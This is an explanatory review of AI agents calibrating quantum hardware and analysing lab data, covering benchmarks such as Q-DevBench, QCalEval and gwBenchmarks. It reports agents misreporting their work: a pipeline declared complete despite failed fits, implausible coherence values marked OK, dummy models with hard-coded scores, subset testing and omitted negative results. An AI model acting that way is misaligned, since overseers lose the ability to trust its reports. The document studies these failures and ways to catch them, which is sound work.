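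Withholding a control from an agent can leave it unable to fix a fault. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 prepared the tip of a microscope that images single atoms. For safety, the agent couldn't change the drive voltage of the motor that moves the tip across the sample. When the motor jammed, the usual remedy was to increase that voltage, so an operator had to raise it from 170 to 180 V. With nobody on call, the experiment might have stopped.

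### Within every limit and still wrong

All these safeguards keep settings within bounds or restrict who can change them, but none tests whether the experiment makes sense. Cheng and colleagues saw a small example of this problem when the agent was learning to reshape the tip by repeatedly pushing it into the surface. The agent approached the required setting in gradual steps, which would have been the careful choice for a gate voltage. The steps made each push last far longer than the agent had planned, and the operator had to correct it.

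The Duke and Maryland researchers state that a script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless sequence. They expect the agent to catch such errors itself as it compares results and revises its code. That is plausible when a bad calibration produces a visibly poor signal, but the labelling bug in the Pasqal experiments is a reason for doubt. The agent attributed the bug to the hardware, and no check on hardware settings would have found it.

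## Calibrating a machine with code the agent wrote

Calibration is the best case for running an agent's code without review, because the machine's output shows whether the code worked. For example, the pulse with the unit error excited the atom in only 6% of shots. An agent calibrating the pulse knows that it should excite the atom every time, so it can tell that the pulse failed. It then lengthens the pulse until it excites the atom in every shot, which takes about 3.1 µs instead of 0.5 µs. The pulse is slower than it should be, but it works even though nobody found the unit error.

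Researchers also usually know roughly what the answer should be, from the chip's design or last week's values. Each step uses the result of the one before, so a bad value often spoils the next measurement. But the machine returns only raw counts. A program has to fit a curve to them to get a frequency or a lifetime, and errors in the fit are not always obvious.

### One round of calibration

A typical round for one qubit has four steps:

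1. **Spectroscopy.** The program sweeps the frequency of the drive and looks for the point where the qubit responds.
2. **Rabi measurement.** The program keeps that frequency and makes the pulse longer in small steps. The share of excited shots rises and falls as sin²(Ωt/2). The length at the first maximum takes the qubit fully from one state to the other, and physicists call this the π pulse.
3. **Ramsey measurement.** The program applies half a π pulse, waits for a time τ, applies the other half and measures the qubit. During the wait, the qubit and the drive run like two clocks, and the result depends on how far apart they have drifted.
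4. **Decision.** The agent accepts the values, repeats a measurement with other settings or goes back to an earlier step.

If the two clocks differ by a frequency Δ, the share of excited shots in the Ramsey measurement is typically

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + C\,e^{-(\tau/T_2^*)^2}\cos(2\pi\Delta\tau)\right]$$

where C is the contrast at the start. The coherence time T₂* describes how long the qubit keeps a predictable phase. Programs often add a known offset, say 100 kHz. If the result then oscillates at 104 kHz, the drive is 4 kHz further from the qubit than intended, and the program can correct it. Without the offset, the agent would see the size of the error but not its direction.

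### Five stages on a trapped ion

The trap at Duke holds a calcium ion next to a molecular ion, and the two share their motion. The agent described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the calibration code for this trap from scratch, and the safety filter checked each script. A short prompt started each of the five stages: cooling the ions with a laser, finding the qubit's frequency, cooling the ions further, taking a Rabi measurement and taking a Ramsey measurement.

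Four of the five stages needed no advice from the operator, but they did need facts about the apparatus. For the first stage, the operator supplied the laser's direction, its power at each setting and the approximate width of the beam. For the second, the operator added the polarisation, the magnetic field, the frequencies at which the ions vibrate and rough values for the drive. A laboratory can write these facts down once, but a newcomer couldn't guess them.

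The third stage, sideband cooling, needed advice. An ion's vibration has evenly spaced energy levels, and each step between them is a phonon. A laser tuned slightly below the qubit's frequency excites the ion and removes a phonon, and one tuned slightly above adds a phonon. An ion with no phonons left can't respond to the lower frequency, so the ratio R of the two responses gives the mean number of phonons:

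$$\bar{n} = \frac{R}{1-R}$$

The agent's early results fluctuated. The operator told it to scan across each response and fit a curve instead of reading a single point, to take more shots, and to stop only when the fit was as close to the data as the noise allowed. The final mean phonon numbers were 0.20 ± 0.06 when the two ions move together and 0.45 ± 0.09 when they move in opposite directions, so both motions were close to their lowest energy level. The formula assumes that the phonons are distributed as they would be at a single temperature, which sideband cooling does not guarantee, so the true means could be somewhat higher.

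The first version of the cooling sequence took about 80 ms. When the operator asked for something faster, the agent switched from alternating laser pulses to running both lasers at once. This cut the sequence to 19 ms with similar final phonon numbers. Nothing in the data had shown that 80 ms was too long, and someone who didn't know how long such a sequence normally takes might have kept the slower version.

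The Rabi measurement gave a π pulse of 4.97 µs and a contrast of 0.975, and the Ramsey measurement gave a coherence time of 904 ± 32 µs. The researchers report that the pulse length and contrast matched those from routine manual operation. They plan a fuller comparison that alternates the agent's calibrations with those run by the laboratory's own code.

### Cancelling the field from the mains

The second task at Duke was harder and less standard. Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and shifts the ion's frequency. The agent had to measure this field by its effect on the ion, then produce an opposing field with a waveform generator and a coil.

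The calibration began with two settings for the whole waveform, a strength and a time delay. Adjusting these helped a good deal at first, then stopped helping. The field contains several harmonics (multiples of 60 Hz), and a delay shifts the phase of each in proportion to its frequency. A delay of 1 ms, for example, shifts the 60 Hz part by about 22° and the 180 Hz part by about 65°. The coil and its amplifier shift the harmonics by amounts that don't follow this pattern, so no single delay can cancel all the shifts. The solution was to measure how the hardware changes each harmonic and correct each one separately.

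The operator repeatedly had to advise the agent, helping it to choose the coherence time as its measure of success, describe the phase of the compensation correctly, and recognise artefacts in the fits that would have made the coherence look longer than it was. Recognising such artefacts matters most to someone without an expert, who could mistake the error for success.

The researchers then measured the coherence with and without the compensation. They also varied whether each shot started at the same point in the mains cycle, which is known as triggering, or at a random point.

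| Start of each shot | Compensation off | Compensation on |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Contrast collapses near 180 µs, then partly returns | 1,483 ± 73 µs |
| Same point in the mains cycle | 1,497 ± 79 µs | 1,436 ± 75 µs |

Triggering makes the field the same in every shot but doesn't remove it. The compensation reaches the same coherence time without triggering, which is good evidence that it cancels the field. The researchers describe the gain as close to tenfold, but this compares a coherence time with a collapse at 180 µs, which they say is not a coherence time. These figures also can't be compared with the earlier 904 µs, because this task used a transition about twice as sensitive to magnetic fields.

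### Why the agent didn't change course

Afterwards, the Duke researchers asked the same model, in separate new conversations, the questions it had failed to raise during the task. It answered correctly, naming the right model for the decay, working out the correction for each harmonic and explaining what the triggered measurement meant. During the task, it had instead used a default curve, kept adjusting the two settings and repeatedly reported that it had converged.

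They conclude that the agent had the physics knowledge but didn't detect when its approach was exhausted. They attribute this to the long conversation about tuning two settings, which made further tuning the most likely continuation. They add that their evidence comes from one campaign with specific versions of the model.

The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. To ask how each harmonic responds to the hardware, someone must already suspect that the harmonics behave differently, and that suspicion is most of the discovery. The researchers accept that giving the model a clean question can't test whether it would have raised the question itself. For someone without the training to ask it, whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it makes little practical difference.

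They suggest that software could detect a poor fit and make the agent criticise its model, or restart the agent at intervals with a fresh statement of the goal. They are also building a version with a second agent whose only task is to watch for stalled work. Checking for a poor fit is useful, but it would miss an artefact that fits well.

### Agents that run the laboratory's own code

Most other calibration agents write much less code. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, an earlier system at Oxford that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model long since overtaken. People wrote the code for each experiment, described the procedures in ordinary language and supplied example plots of success and failure. The agents chose among these experiments and filled in the settings. On a set of 80 instructions,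 they produced the correct call 97% of the time.

Cao and colleagues deliberately set a qubit's parameters wrong and had the agents recalibrate it. In one Ramsey measurement, the agents saw too few oscillations to estimate the frequency, so they repeated it over a longer time. The agents then spent three hours searching for settings that would link two qubits. The researchers had given them the rules a human would use, such as raising the pulse strength after a success and lowering it after a failure. The researchers could compare the settings the agents found with a map from a separate overnight measurement, which the agents hadn't seen.

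In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) report a much larger case in Beijing, though their system has little in common with vibe coding. Their agent was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with extra training on calibration records, running in Claude Code. It characterised 108 of 112 superconducting qubits in 4.7 hours. They estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours.

The model wrote control code in the first phase, on a one-qubit chip, while experts reviewed every plot. In the second phase, on 16 qubits, it called an expert whenever it met an unknown error. The results became skills with fixed rules for accepting each measurement. In the third phase, on the 112-qubit chip, the model ran existing scripts, and the published transcript begins with an instruction not to write its own. Xu and colleagues report no human intervention in this phase, although the 4.7 hours include time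 someone spent reconnecting cables by hand.

On the same chip, the median coherence time was 7.9 µs after the agent's calibration and 14.4 µs after the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where magnetic noise affects it least, while the agent had only come near that point. Each fit could meet its criteria even though the qubit was not at its best setting.

The transcript also contains results that should have stopped the run. All 25 Ramsey fits in one group of qubits failed. The agent tried to write a script to repeat them but couldn't transfer it to the laboratory's computer. It then reported the pipeline as complete, noting the failure. In the other three groups, it marked all 83 fits as OK, but the median coherence times ranged from about 19 µs to 3,433 µs. The qubits' energy lifetime, T₁, was about 70 µs, and coherence can't last longer than twice that. The highest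 median was about 25 times this limit, and a one-line check could have caught it. The published comparison includes 102 valid coherence fits, so it must draw on further measurements or a different analysis.

With one of the skills, the operator types a cable's number and how many devices it should connect to, and the agent finds the devices' resonances and compares the number of peaks with the number expected. According to Xu and colleagues, this lets a non-expert get output that normally needs sustained expert attention. They ran it on 14 cables serving 98 planned qubits, but they don't report how many resonances it identified correctly.

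Extra training can also introduce errors. When Xu and colleagues gave their models a new skill for a different chip, the best version followed it in all six sessions, with one brief slip. A second version, with the same underlying model but different training data, in some sessions used the two test pulses prescribed by its old skill instead of the three required by the new one. A user who hadn't read both skills would have had no reason to notice the error.

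In the 90-day deployment on neutral atoms, the laboratory's own fitting code was safer than the agent's. Guo and colleagues found that when the agent wrote its own script to fit the data, it sometimes reported a single failed fit as a failed experiment. Its decisions became stable once they made it use the laboratory's existing routine, which retries the fit from different starting values. Settings left over from the previous experiment were another risk. In one example, the pulse length still held a list of values, which would have silently added a second scan. The agent found such settings directly once the skill explained what each one meant.

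The agent also handled one ambiguous reading well. It found a laser 107 MHz away from its proper frequency, and a second reading seven seconds later put it 565 MHz away. The agent couldn't determine the cause, so it asked. An experimentalist had been adjusting the laser by hand, which the agent could not have worked out from the two readings.

### Two accounts from companies

OpenAI published the MIT work, and two of the five people who wrote it work for OpenAI. The MIT researchers built the system and ran the experiments, while OpenAI's staff advised on the agent and commented on the text. The chip had six separate qubits, four with fixed frequencies and two with tunable ones. Yankelevich and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 40 target measurements on the fixed-frequency qubits and that researchers intervened to improve four of them.

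That is a good result, but somebody had to look at the results to know which four measurements needed work, so the other 36 could not have gone unreviewed. The agent also relied on the group's own control software and on skills that the researchers had refined over several months. The case study doesn't compare the agent's values with a second set measured by hand. The first qubit's coherence time does pass one simple check, since at 59 µs it is just below the 64 µs limit set by the qubit's energy lifetime.

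The agent did worse on a tunable qubit, whose frequency changes with an applied current. The signal was faint, and the agent needed a lot of instruction to trace the frequency curve. It accepted one scan in which the qubit had probably moved out of the measured range. After a researcher pointed this out, the agent found the missing part of the curve with wider scans. The final scan still contains an unexplained asymmetry, and Yankelevich and colleagues write that judging whether such features matter takes experience.

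OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) acknowledges that experienced researchers may still find the best settings faster. The main benefit was that measurements could run overnight. In one case the agent monitored an automated series of 200 measurements for twelve hours and then investigated some that had failed.

The second account comes from QuEra, an American company that builds neutral-atom processors. Its machines need lasers at very precise frequencies, and a disturbance can knock a laser off its target. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* explains that the laser can then settle at a wrong frequency, where it stays steady and looks locked. A program that checked only for steadiness would report success, so the new controller compares the laser with an absolute wavelength reference before it accepts the lock.

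QuEra (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude developed and validated the logic of this controller. Claude worked on a dedicated test system through the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic helped develop, and within safety limits that people set. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* reports that four specialists had needed two to three weeks to write an earlier recovery script. In formal tests, the new controller recovered from 695 of 700 disturbances, most of them in less than six seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a human expert.

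According to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*, the controller never falsely reported a recovery. It could have done so only in the five trials that ended without a recovery. The evidence is probably stronger than five trials alone would provide, since the controller may have rejected many wrong frequencies before its 695 successes. But all the figures come from QuEra, and the press reports only repeat them. The wavelength reference is independent of the lock, but no outside group has published its own test of the controller.

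QuEra's arrangement is still one of the easier ones to trust. Claude wrote a program that can stay unchanged, and QuEra tested it hundreds of times against a clear standard. An agent that writes new code for each measurement can't build a test record like that for any one program.

| Laboratory and model | What the agent wrote | What people prepared | Who intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, Claude Opus 4.8 | All the calibration scripts | Facts about the apparatus, safety limits | The operator, in one of five stages and repeatedly in the field task |
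| Oxford, GPT-4o | Calls to existing experiments | Experiment code, procedures, example plots | No one during the runs, according to Cao and colleagues |
| Beijing, 112 qubits, Qwen | Control code in the first phase, an unsuccessful repeat script in the third | Measurement scripts; experts helped build the skills | Experts in the first two phases |
| Beijing, neutral atoms, GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | Some analysis scripts | Measurement programs, skills, analysis routines | Experimentalists supervised throughout |
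| MIT, GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra analysis in a notebook | Control software, template code, skills | Researchers, for 4 of 40 measurements and much of the tunable qubit |
| QuEra, Claude | The logic of the laser controller | Safety limits | No one during a recovery, according to QuEra |

### When a good number misleads

The mains field at Duke shows how a wrong model can fit well. Suppose the only disturbance is a 60 Hz wave that shifts the ion's frequency by up to 2.1 kHz, about the size that the researchers measured (the real field also had harmonics). Shots that start at different points in the cycle drift apart in a regular way, and the contrast follows

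$$\left|J_0(2\pi a\tau)\right|$$

where a is 2.1 kHz and J₀ is a Bessel function, which oscillates and slowly shrinks. An agent that assumes ordinary decay would fit the Gaussian curve from the Ramsey formula instead. The table compares the true contrast with a Gaussian that matches its early part.

| Waiting time | Contrast with the mains field | Gaussian with T₂* = 152 µs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 89% | 90% |
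| 100 µs | 61% | 65% |
| 182 µs | 0% | 24% |
| 300 µs | 40% | 2% |

An agent that stopped measuring at 100 µs would see a good fit and report a coherence time of about 150 µs. That number is plausible, but it suggests that random noise causes the decay, when the cause is a regular field that the laboratory could cancel. If the agent measured for longer, it would see the contrast return, which would reveal the mistake unless the agent dismissed the return as a few bad points.

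A measure of success can also improve while the device stays the same. When the Duke researchers turned on triggering, the coherence time rose to about 1,500 µs, but the magnetic field around the ion was as strong as before. That is good enough for some experiments, but an agent told only to maximise the coherence time can meet that goal by triggering, without cancelling any of the field.

Other simple checks can catch errors even when the fit is good. Xu and colleagues accept a fit only if R², a measure of how closely the curve follows the data, is above 0.9. A high R² doesn't show that the agent has found the right transition, so their skill repeats the Rabi measurement with a stronger drive. Doubling the drive strength should double the speed of the oscillation. If the drive is exciting a higher level with two photons at once, the speed roughly quadruples, and the agent goes back to spectroscopy.

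The calibration can also be checked with a measurement that the agent didn't use for tuning. Guo and colleagues test their single-qubit pulses with randomised benchmarking, which applies a long series of random operations followed by one that should undo them all. Small errors in the pulses add up, so a qubit that returns to its starting state after 99 operations has well-calibrated pulses. For two-qubit operations, their agent uses a benchmark score to choose among many settings and reports the best. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the chosen setting needs to be measured again before anyone relies on its score.

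## Drawing conclusions from the measurements

An agent that studies a new material has less information to guide it than one that calibrates a qubit. It has to turn the data into a physical quantity, such as a temperature or an energy gap, and then decide what that quantity means. Agents have been much better at taking data than at drawing conclusions from it where researchers have scored the two separately.

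### Good measurements, poor analysis

Cai and colleagues, who built the instrMCP software, also built Q-DevBench, a set of 37 tasks from real experiments in condensed-matter physics (roughly, the physics of solids). Eighteen involve electrical measurements on devices such as stacked graphene, 17 involve images from microscopes that scan a surface with a fine probe, and two involve calibration or choosing between models. Physicists contributed the data and task descriptions and checked the marking schemes.

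For each task, software turns the recorded data into a virtual instrument. For example, when the agent sets a magnetic field and a gate voltage, the instrument returns what the original experimenters measured at those settings, or interpolates between neighbouring points. The agent isn't allowed to open the data files. It has to find the instruments, plan and run the sweeps, and analyse the results, as it would in a laboratory.

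Cai and colleagues tested ten configurations, each consisting of a model set to a particular reasoning effort and run in its own company's harness. Each configuration attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones have since replaced them all. GPT-5.2 graded the runs from 0 to 4, where 2 means partial credit with significant gaps. The average score was 1.89, and the best configuration, which used Opus 4.6, averaged 2.22.

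The gaps were mostly in the analysis. Every configuration met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instruments, setting up sweeps and collecting data, but only 28–46% of the criteria for analysis, such as choosing the right formula, extracting a number and interpreting the physics. Errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of everything missing from the answers, and errors in operating the instruments for about 1.5%. Unlike the pass rates, those two shares exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because about three quarters of the criteria concern analysis.

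Higher reasoning effort raised the scores of two models by about 0.1 points, which could be chance. Scores rose much more when the questions were narrower. Cai and colleagues had software generate 47 further tasks from published papers, and nine of the configurations averaged 3.07 on these, compared with 1.88 on the original set. The researchers think the generated tasks need less analysis and fewer judgements about physics. An agent may therefore do well when someone has already worked out exactly what to extract, but poorly when it has to work that out itself.

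### From voltage and current to a temperature

In one task, the agent measures the voltage across a thin superconductor at many currents and temperatures, then has to find the temperature of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition. In very thin superconductors, small whirlpools of current called vortices form pairs, and the two vortices in each pair rotate in opposite directions. The pairs hold together until the temperature rises above the transition, when heat breaks them apart and the free vortices cause electrical resistance.

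A strong current can also break pairs below the transition, so the voltage there rises faster than the current:

$$V \propto I^{a}$$

In an ordinary metal, *a* is 1, which is Ohm's law. In an ideal thin superconductor, *a* jumps from 1 to 3 as the sample cools through the transition, and keeps growing as it cools further. On logarithmic axes the power law is a straight line with slope *a*, so the program fits a line at each temperature and reports the temperature at which the slope is 3, which is the answer Cai and colleagues expect.

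The program can run without errors and still fit the wrong points. Suppose that, exactly at the transition, the voltage grows as I³ up to a certain current. Above that current, the superconductivity breaks down and the voltage grows in proportion to I. The sweep runs from a tenth of that current to ten times it. The table shows the slopes a standard fit would give for this idealised, noise-free curve.

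| Points in the fit | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part where V grows as I³ | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Whole sweep, points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Whole sweep, points evenly spaced in current | 1.4 | 0.91 |

All three fits would pass the test Xu and colleagues used for their qubits, which required an R² above 0.9. A simple sweep with equal steps produces the last row, because about nine tenths of its points lie in the region where the superconductivity has already broken down. The slope rises as the sample cools, so a program that underestimates it will report too low a transition temperature.

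Even a good fit to the right points can mislead if the sample isn't what the theory assumes. In *Non-linear IV characteristics in two-dimensional superconductors*, Venditti, Biscaras and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of analysis to two materials. In a film of niobium nitride, the critical temperature they derived from the exponents was about 10% higher than the temperature at which the resistance vanished, a difference that the measuring current can explain. At the interface between two oxides, the derived temperature was about 80% higher.

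They explain the oxide results by proposing that different patches become superconducting at different temperatures. A rising current stops the weaker patches from superconducting, so the voltage grows faster than the current without any vortex pairs breaking. An agent could catch the mistake by measuring the resistance at low current, if it thought to compare the temperature where that resistance vanishes with the supposed BKT transition temperature. A BKT transition far above the temperature where the resistance vanishes makes no sense.

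The expected answer is also an idealisation, because *a* = 3 marks the transition only if the jump is sharp. *Effects of critical temperature inhomogeneities on the voltage-current characteristics* (2011) notes that measured jumps are much smoother than the theory of uniform superconductors predicts. Venditti and colleagues write that in a real film with a smeared jump, the temperature at which *a* reaches 3 has no particular significance. An agent could get full marks on this task and still report a number that a specialist would want to qualify.

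### The same tasks with clean data

The agents may have analysed the data badly because they didn't know enough physics, or because something went wrong earlier in the session. To find out which, Cai and colleagues gave nine of the ten configurations the original data files and asked only for the analysis. The share of analysis criteria met rose for all nine, by 0.26 on average. Opus 4.6 went from 0.46 to 0.79 and GPT-5.3-codex from 0.44 to 0.81.

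This closes about two thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis, so the models could evidently do much of the analysis they had failed to do in the full runs. It doesn't show why they had failed, because two things changed at once. The agents no longer had to run a measurement session, which fills the model's working context with tool calls and decisions, and they got clean reference data instead of the data they had collected. If an agent had swept too narrow a range and missed the transition, the reference file would have fixed that without any improvement in reasoning. The file may also have shown which range was worth measuring, since a physicist had chosen it.

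A fairer comparison would be to give a fresh agent the data that the first agent collected. If the fresh agent did well, the long session probably caused the first agent's errors, and if it did badly, the cause was probably the data or the physics. A laboratory can easily do this by saving the raw data and starting the analysis in a new conversation. Even with clean data, the two best configurations missed about a fifth of the analysis criteria.

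The measurement scores would probably be lower on real instruments. The virtual ones don't drift, and they have no hysteresis, so a reading never depends on earlier settings. Most have no added noise, and the agent isn't penalised for a slow sweep. An agent that didn't wait for a magnet to settle wouldn't lose marks for it.

### Newer models on real devices

*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real instruments at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory. The agent had to work out how the sheets in two graphene devices were stacked, which affects their electronic properties. An expert had already measured both devices, and neither the agent nor its operator could see the answers. The agent agreed with the expert both times and stated the same level of confidence.

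That is encouraging, but a random guess would get both right one time in six, because there were only two possible answers for one device and three for the other. The reasoning is more informative. The agent had a knowledge base with 29 written procedures, about 45,000 words in all. Gomez and colleagues removed everything except the software tools and had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 measure the four-layer device again. Both still chose sensible measurements, but they took too little data to support their claims. Opus 5 gave the wrong stacking order. Fable 5 gave the right one, but an expert judged two of its four lines of evidence to be wrong, which a check of the final answer alone would not have revealed.

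In every session on that device, the agents at first misread a pair of resistance peaks, which the procedures don't cover. Agents that had the procedures inferred the stacking order from other evidence, so the misreading didn't affect their answer. Without the procedures, Opus 5 used one of the peaks to rule out the correct answer.

The knowledge base also has a rule that a feature counts as absent only if the measurement could have detected it. That didn't prevent a false negative in a separate experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched another device for superconductivity. The agent stopped just short of the region where the resistance vanishes and concluded that the device didn't superconduct. It found the superconductivity only after the operator pointed out that it hadn't covered the whole accessible range. The researchers already knew that the device superconducts, but with a new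 material the search might have ended with the wrong conclusion.

One of the people who wrote the procedures also graded all the sessions, so the grades may partly reflect how closely the work followed that laboratory's habits. A second expert graded a sample more leniently but still scored every sampled session that used the procedures above the two that did not. Anthropic, which makes the models, funded the work but had no part in designing or analysing it.

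### Mistaking failure for success

Agents often judge a measurement by looking at a plot. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 samples, 186 of them simulated, from 22 kinds of experiment, mostly calibrations of superconducting qubits and neutral atoms. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. They answered six questions about each sample, from what the plot shows to what the experimenter should do next. Some of the researchers had also built the k-agents system at Oxford.

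The models could describe the plots but often misinterpreted them. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 out of 100 for describing them and 52.7 for judging the experiment's outcome. When an experiment had used poorly chosen settings, the models called the result normal in 60.7% of cases. Of the wrong answers about what had happened, 85% reported success when the experiment had failed. For someone without an expert, a false success is worse than a false alarm because it usually doesn't prompt a second check.

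Cao and colleagues found that the models did well when a failure was obvious, but worse on experiments such as the Ramsey measurement, where a failed run can look much like a good one.

Labelled examples greatly helped the strongest models. When Opus 4.6 was given one labelled plot for each possible outcome beforehand, its diagnosis score rose from 60.5 to 89.4. Several open models did worse with the examples, and Qwen3.5-9B lost 18.4 points. A laboratory can take such examples from its records of routine calibrations, but a new experiment has no such records.

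### Calculating the signal first

Isogawa and colleagues found an easier remedy. Their diamond sensors use nitrogen-vacancy centres, defects in which a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. These defects glow under laser light, and they glow less when a microwave field matches their resonant frequency.

In the main test, three models had to decide whether a microwave sweep contained a resonance. In 72 of the 96 sweeps, the resonance lay outside the swept range. Each model made three attempts at every sweep under each of three conditions. In the first, it got the data and the pulse sequence. In the second, it also got some facts about the apparatus, and in the third it also had to calculate the expected signal before deciding. The table shows how often the models reported a resonance that wasn't there, at the lowest and highest reasoning effort.

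| Model | Data and pulse sequence | With facts about the apparatus | With a calculation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% → 16.7% | 1.4% → 8.3% | 3.2% → 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% → 53.2% | 6.9% → 6.5% | 3.7% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.9% → 45.4% | 9.3% → 2.3% | 0.9% → 0.5% |

Without the extra information, more reasoning made all three models worse, and the newer models raised more false alarms than the oldest. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised every real resonance but also reported 98 false ones, so most of the resonances it reported didn't exist.

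In this apparatus, a resonance should reduce the glow by about 22%. A 12% dip can look convincing to someone who hasn't calculated this. The deepest dip in a sweep without a resonance was 12.7%, and the shallowest dip from a real resonance was 15.4%.

The calculation needs the 22% figure, which came from people who knew the apparatus, but they have to supply it only once. Comparing sweeps may also help. When GPT-5.5 received all 96 sweeps at once, it classified at least 95.8% of them correctly under every condition, including when it wasn't given the facts about the apparatus.

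A calculation is less useful when the agent hasn't thought of the right explanation. In one of three complete experiments, GPT-5.5 had a note in its memory not to treat a successful fit as proof of a resonance. It applied the note too broadly, stopped using fits to set the microwave frequency and used the lowest measured point instead. This left a small error in the frequency, which shifted the later Ramsey signal. The agent didn't consider the frequency error as the cause until a person suggested it.

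Isogawa and colleagues then returned to five moments in that experiment and gave the records to the three models in 1,200 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, suggesting a calibration error in 55% of runs at its second-highest effort. GPT-5.4 never got above 20%. More reasoning effort mostly helped here, unlike in the resonance test, but at one of the five moments no model suggested the error in any of 240 attempts.

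### Numbers with no measurement behind them

Some reported results don't come from any calculation. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested 15 agent configurations on eight modelling tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted dummy models for four of the tasks, with the error scores typed directly into the code. Another language model, Hy3 Preview Free, produced placeholder outputs instead of working models.

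Stronger models reported scores they had computed, but those scores were weaker evidence than they seemed. Claude Opus 4.7 tested its waveform model on 20 of the 200 validation cases, and GPT-5.4 Mini used 64. Several agents replaced the required error measure with a simpler one. The agents often gave no warning in their logs. A search for 21 phrases that might signal a negative result found none in the logs of nine out of 13 agents, although it could have missed admissions that were worded differently.

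These problems didn't distort the final ranking, because Islam and colleagues ignored the agents' own scores. A separate program, which the agents could read but not change, recomputed every score on the full set of validation cases. A laboratory can't cheaply repeat every experiment, but it can keep the raw data where the agent can't alter them and recompute the final number with a program that the agent didn't write.

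AI agents may also invent numbers less often than they put real ones in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-checked 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents, on topics that included quantum computing. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. Searching the files for the reported number would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers, so it is a poor check.

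Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the number's source. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the others were traceable too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, but it doesn't suggest that the number is wrong.

Good records make this kind of tracing easier. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that trace a claim back through saved records. They were more accurate with that system's structured records than with records from other agents. In the graphene experiments, the agent could add cells to the measurement notebook but couldn't edit or delete them, so the code behind each measurement stayed in the notebook.

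An agent's instructions can also forbid invented data, as those in Q-DevBench did, but the analysis can still be wrong even if the agent follows them and keeps a complete record. In the superconductor example, the slope of 1.4 would come from the correct file and run, so an audit that only traced the number to its source would pass it.

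## Measuring how reliably an agent finishes the job

An agent that does a task correctly today may fail at it tomorrow with the same model, prompt and equipment. Language models choose their output partly at random, and in a long task an early choice, such as where to start a sweep, affects every later one. One success therefore shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it will. Reliability matters less to an expert, who can throw away a bad result and run the agent again, than to someone who can't recognise a bad result and so needs the agent to get it right every time.

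### Once, or every time

The pass@k score from code benchmarks requires only one pass in k attempts. A stricter score, pass^k, requires all k attempts to pass. If c of n recorded attempts passed, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The pass^k score is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from a set of n all pass. If two of five attempts pass, only one of the ten possible pairs contains two passes, so pass^2 is 10%, while pass@2, the chance that at least one attempt in a pair passes, is 70%. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a low pass^k next to a high pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.

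The gap can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives results for 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks.

| Model | At least one pass in 20 attempts | All 20 attempts pass (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 22% |

Kimi K3 could do almost every task, but it would do fewer than a fifth of them 20 times in a row. The newer GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of single attempts, and its estimated rate for 20 in a row was 47%, so most of its successes came on tasks it almost always gets right. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate for 20 in a row, at 48%. These percentages don't carry over to laboratories, but the same gap appears in other kinds of work. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to pass instead of one.

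Even a low failure rate adds up over a night of measurements. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each task has only a 36% chance of completing 20 independent tasks without a mistake.

An agent may also reach the same result in a different way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of inconsistency and notes that it makes audits harder. Even if an expert checks the code from one run, the next run may use different code that nobody has checked.

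### A laboratory with a hidden half

QIQCBench measures repeated success on quantum engineering tasks. *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark and Quantum-Harbor, the virtual laboratory it runs on. (This Guo is not the one who led the 90-day deployment in Beijing.) Experts wrote the benchmark's 49 tasks, and a second expert reviewed each one. Thirty-nine are graded pass or fail, seven rank the systems by the quality of their designs, and three only test the software and don't count towards the scores. The tasks range from measuring how fast a drifting qubit loses energy to fitting a program to a machine's layout.

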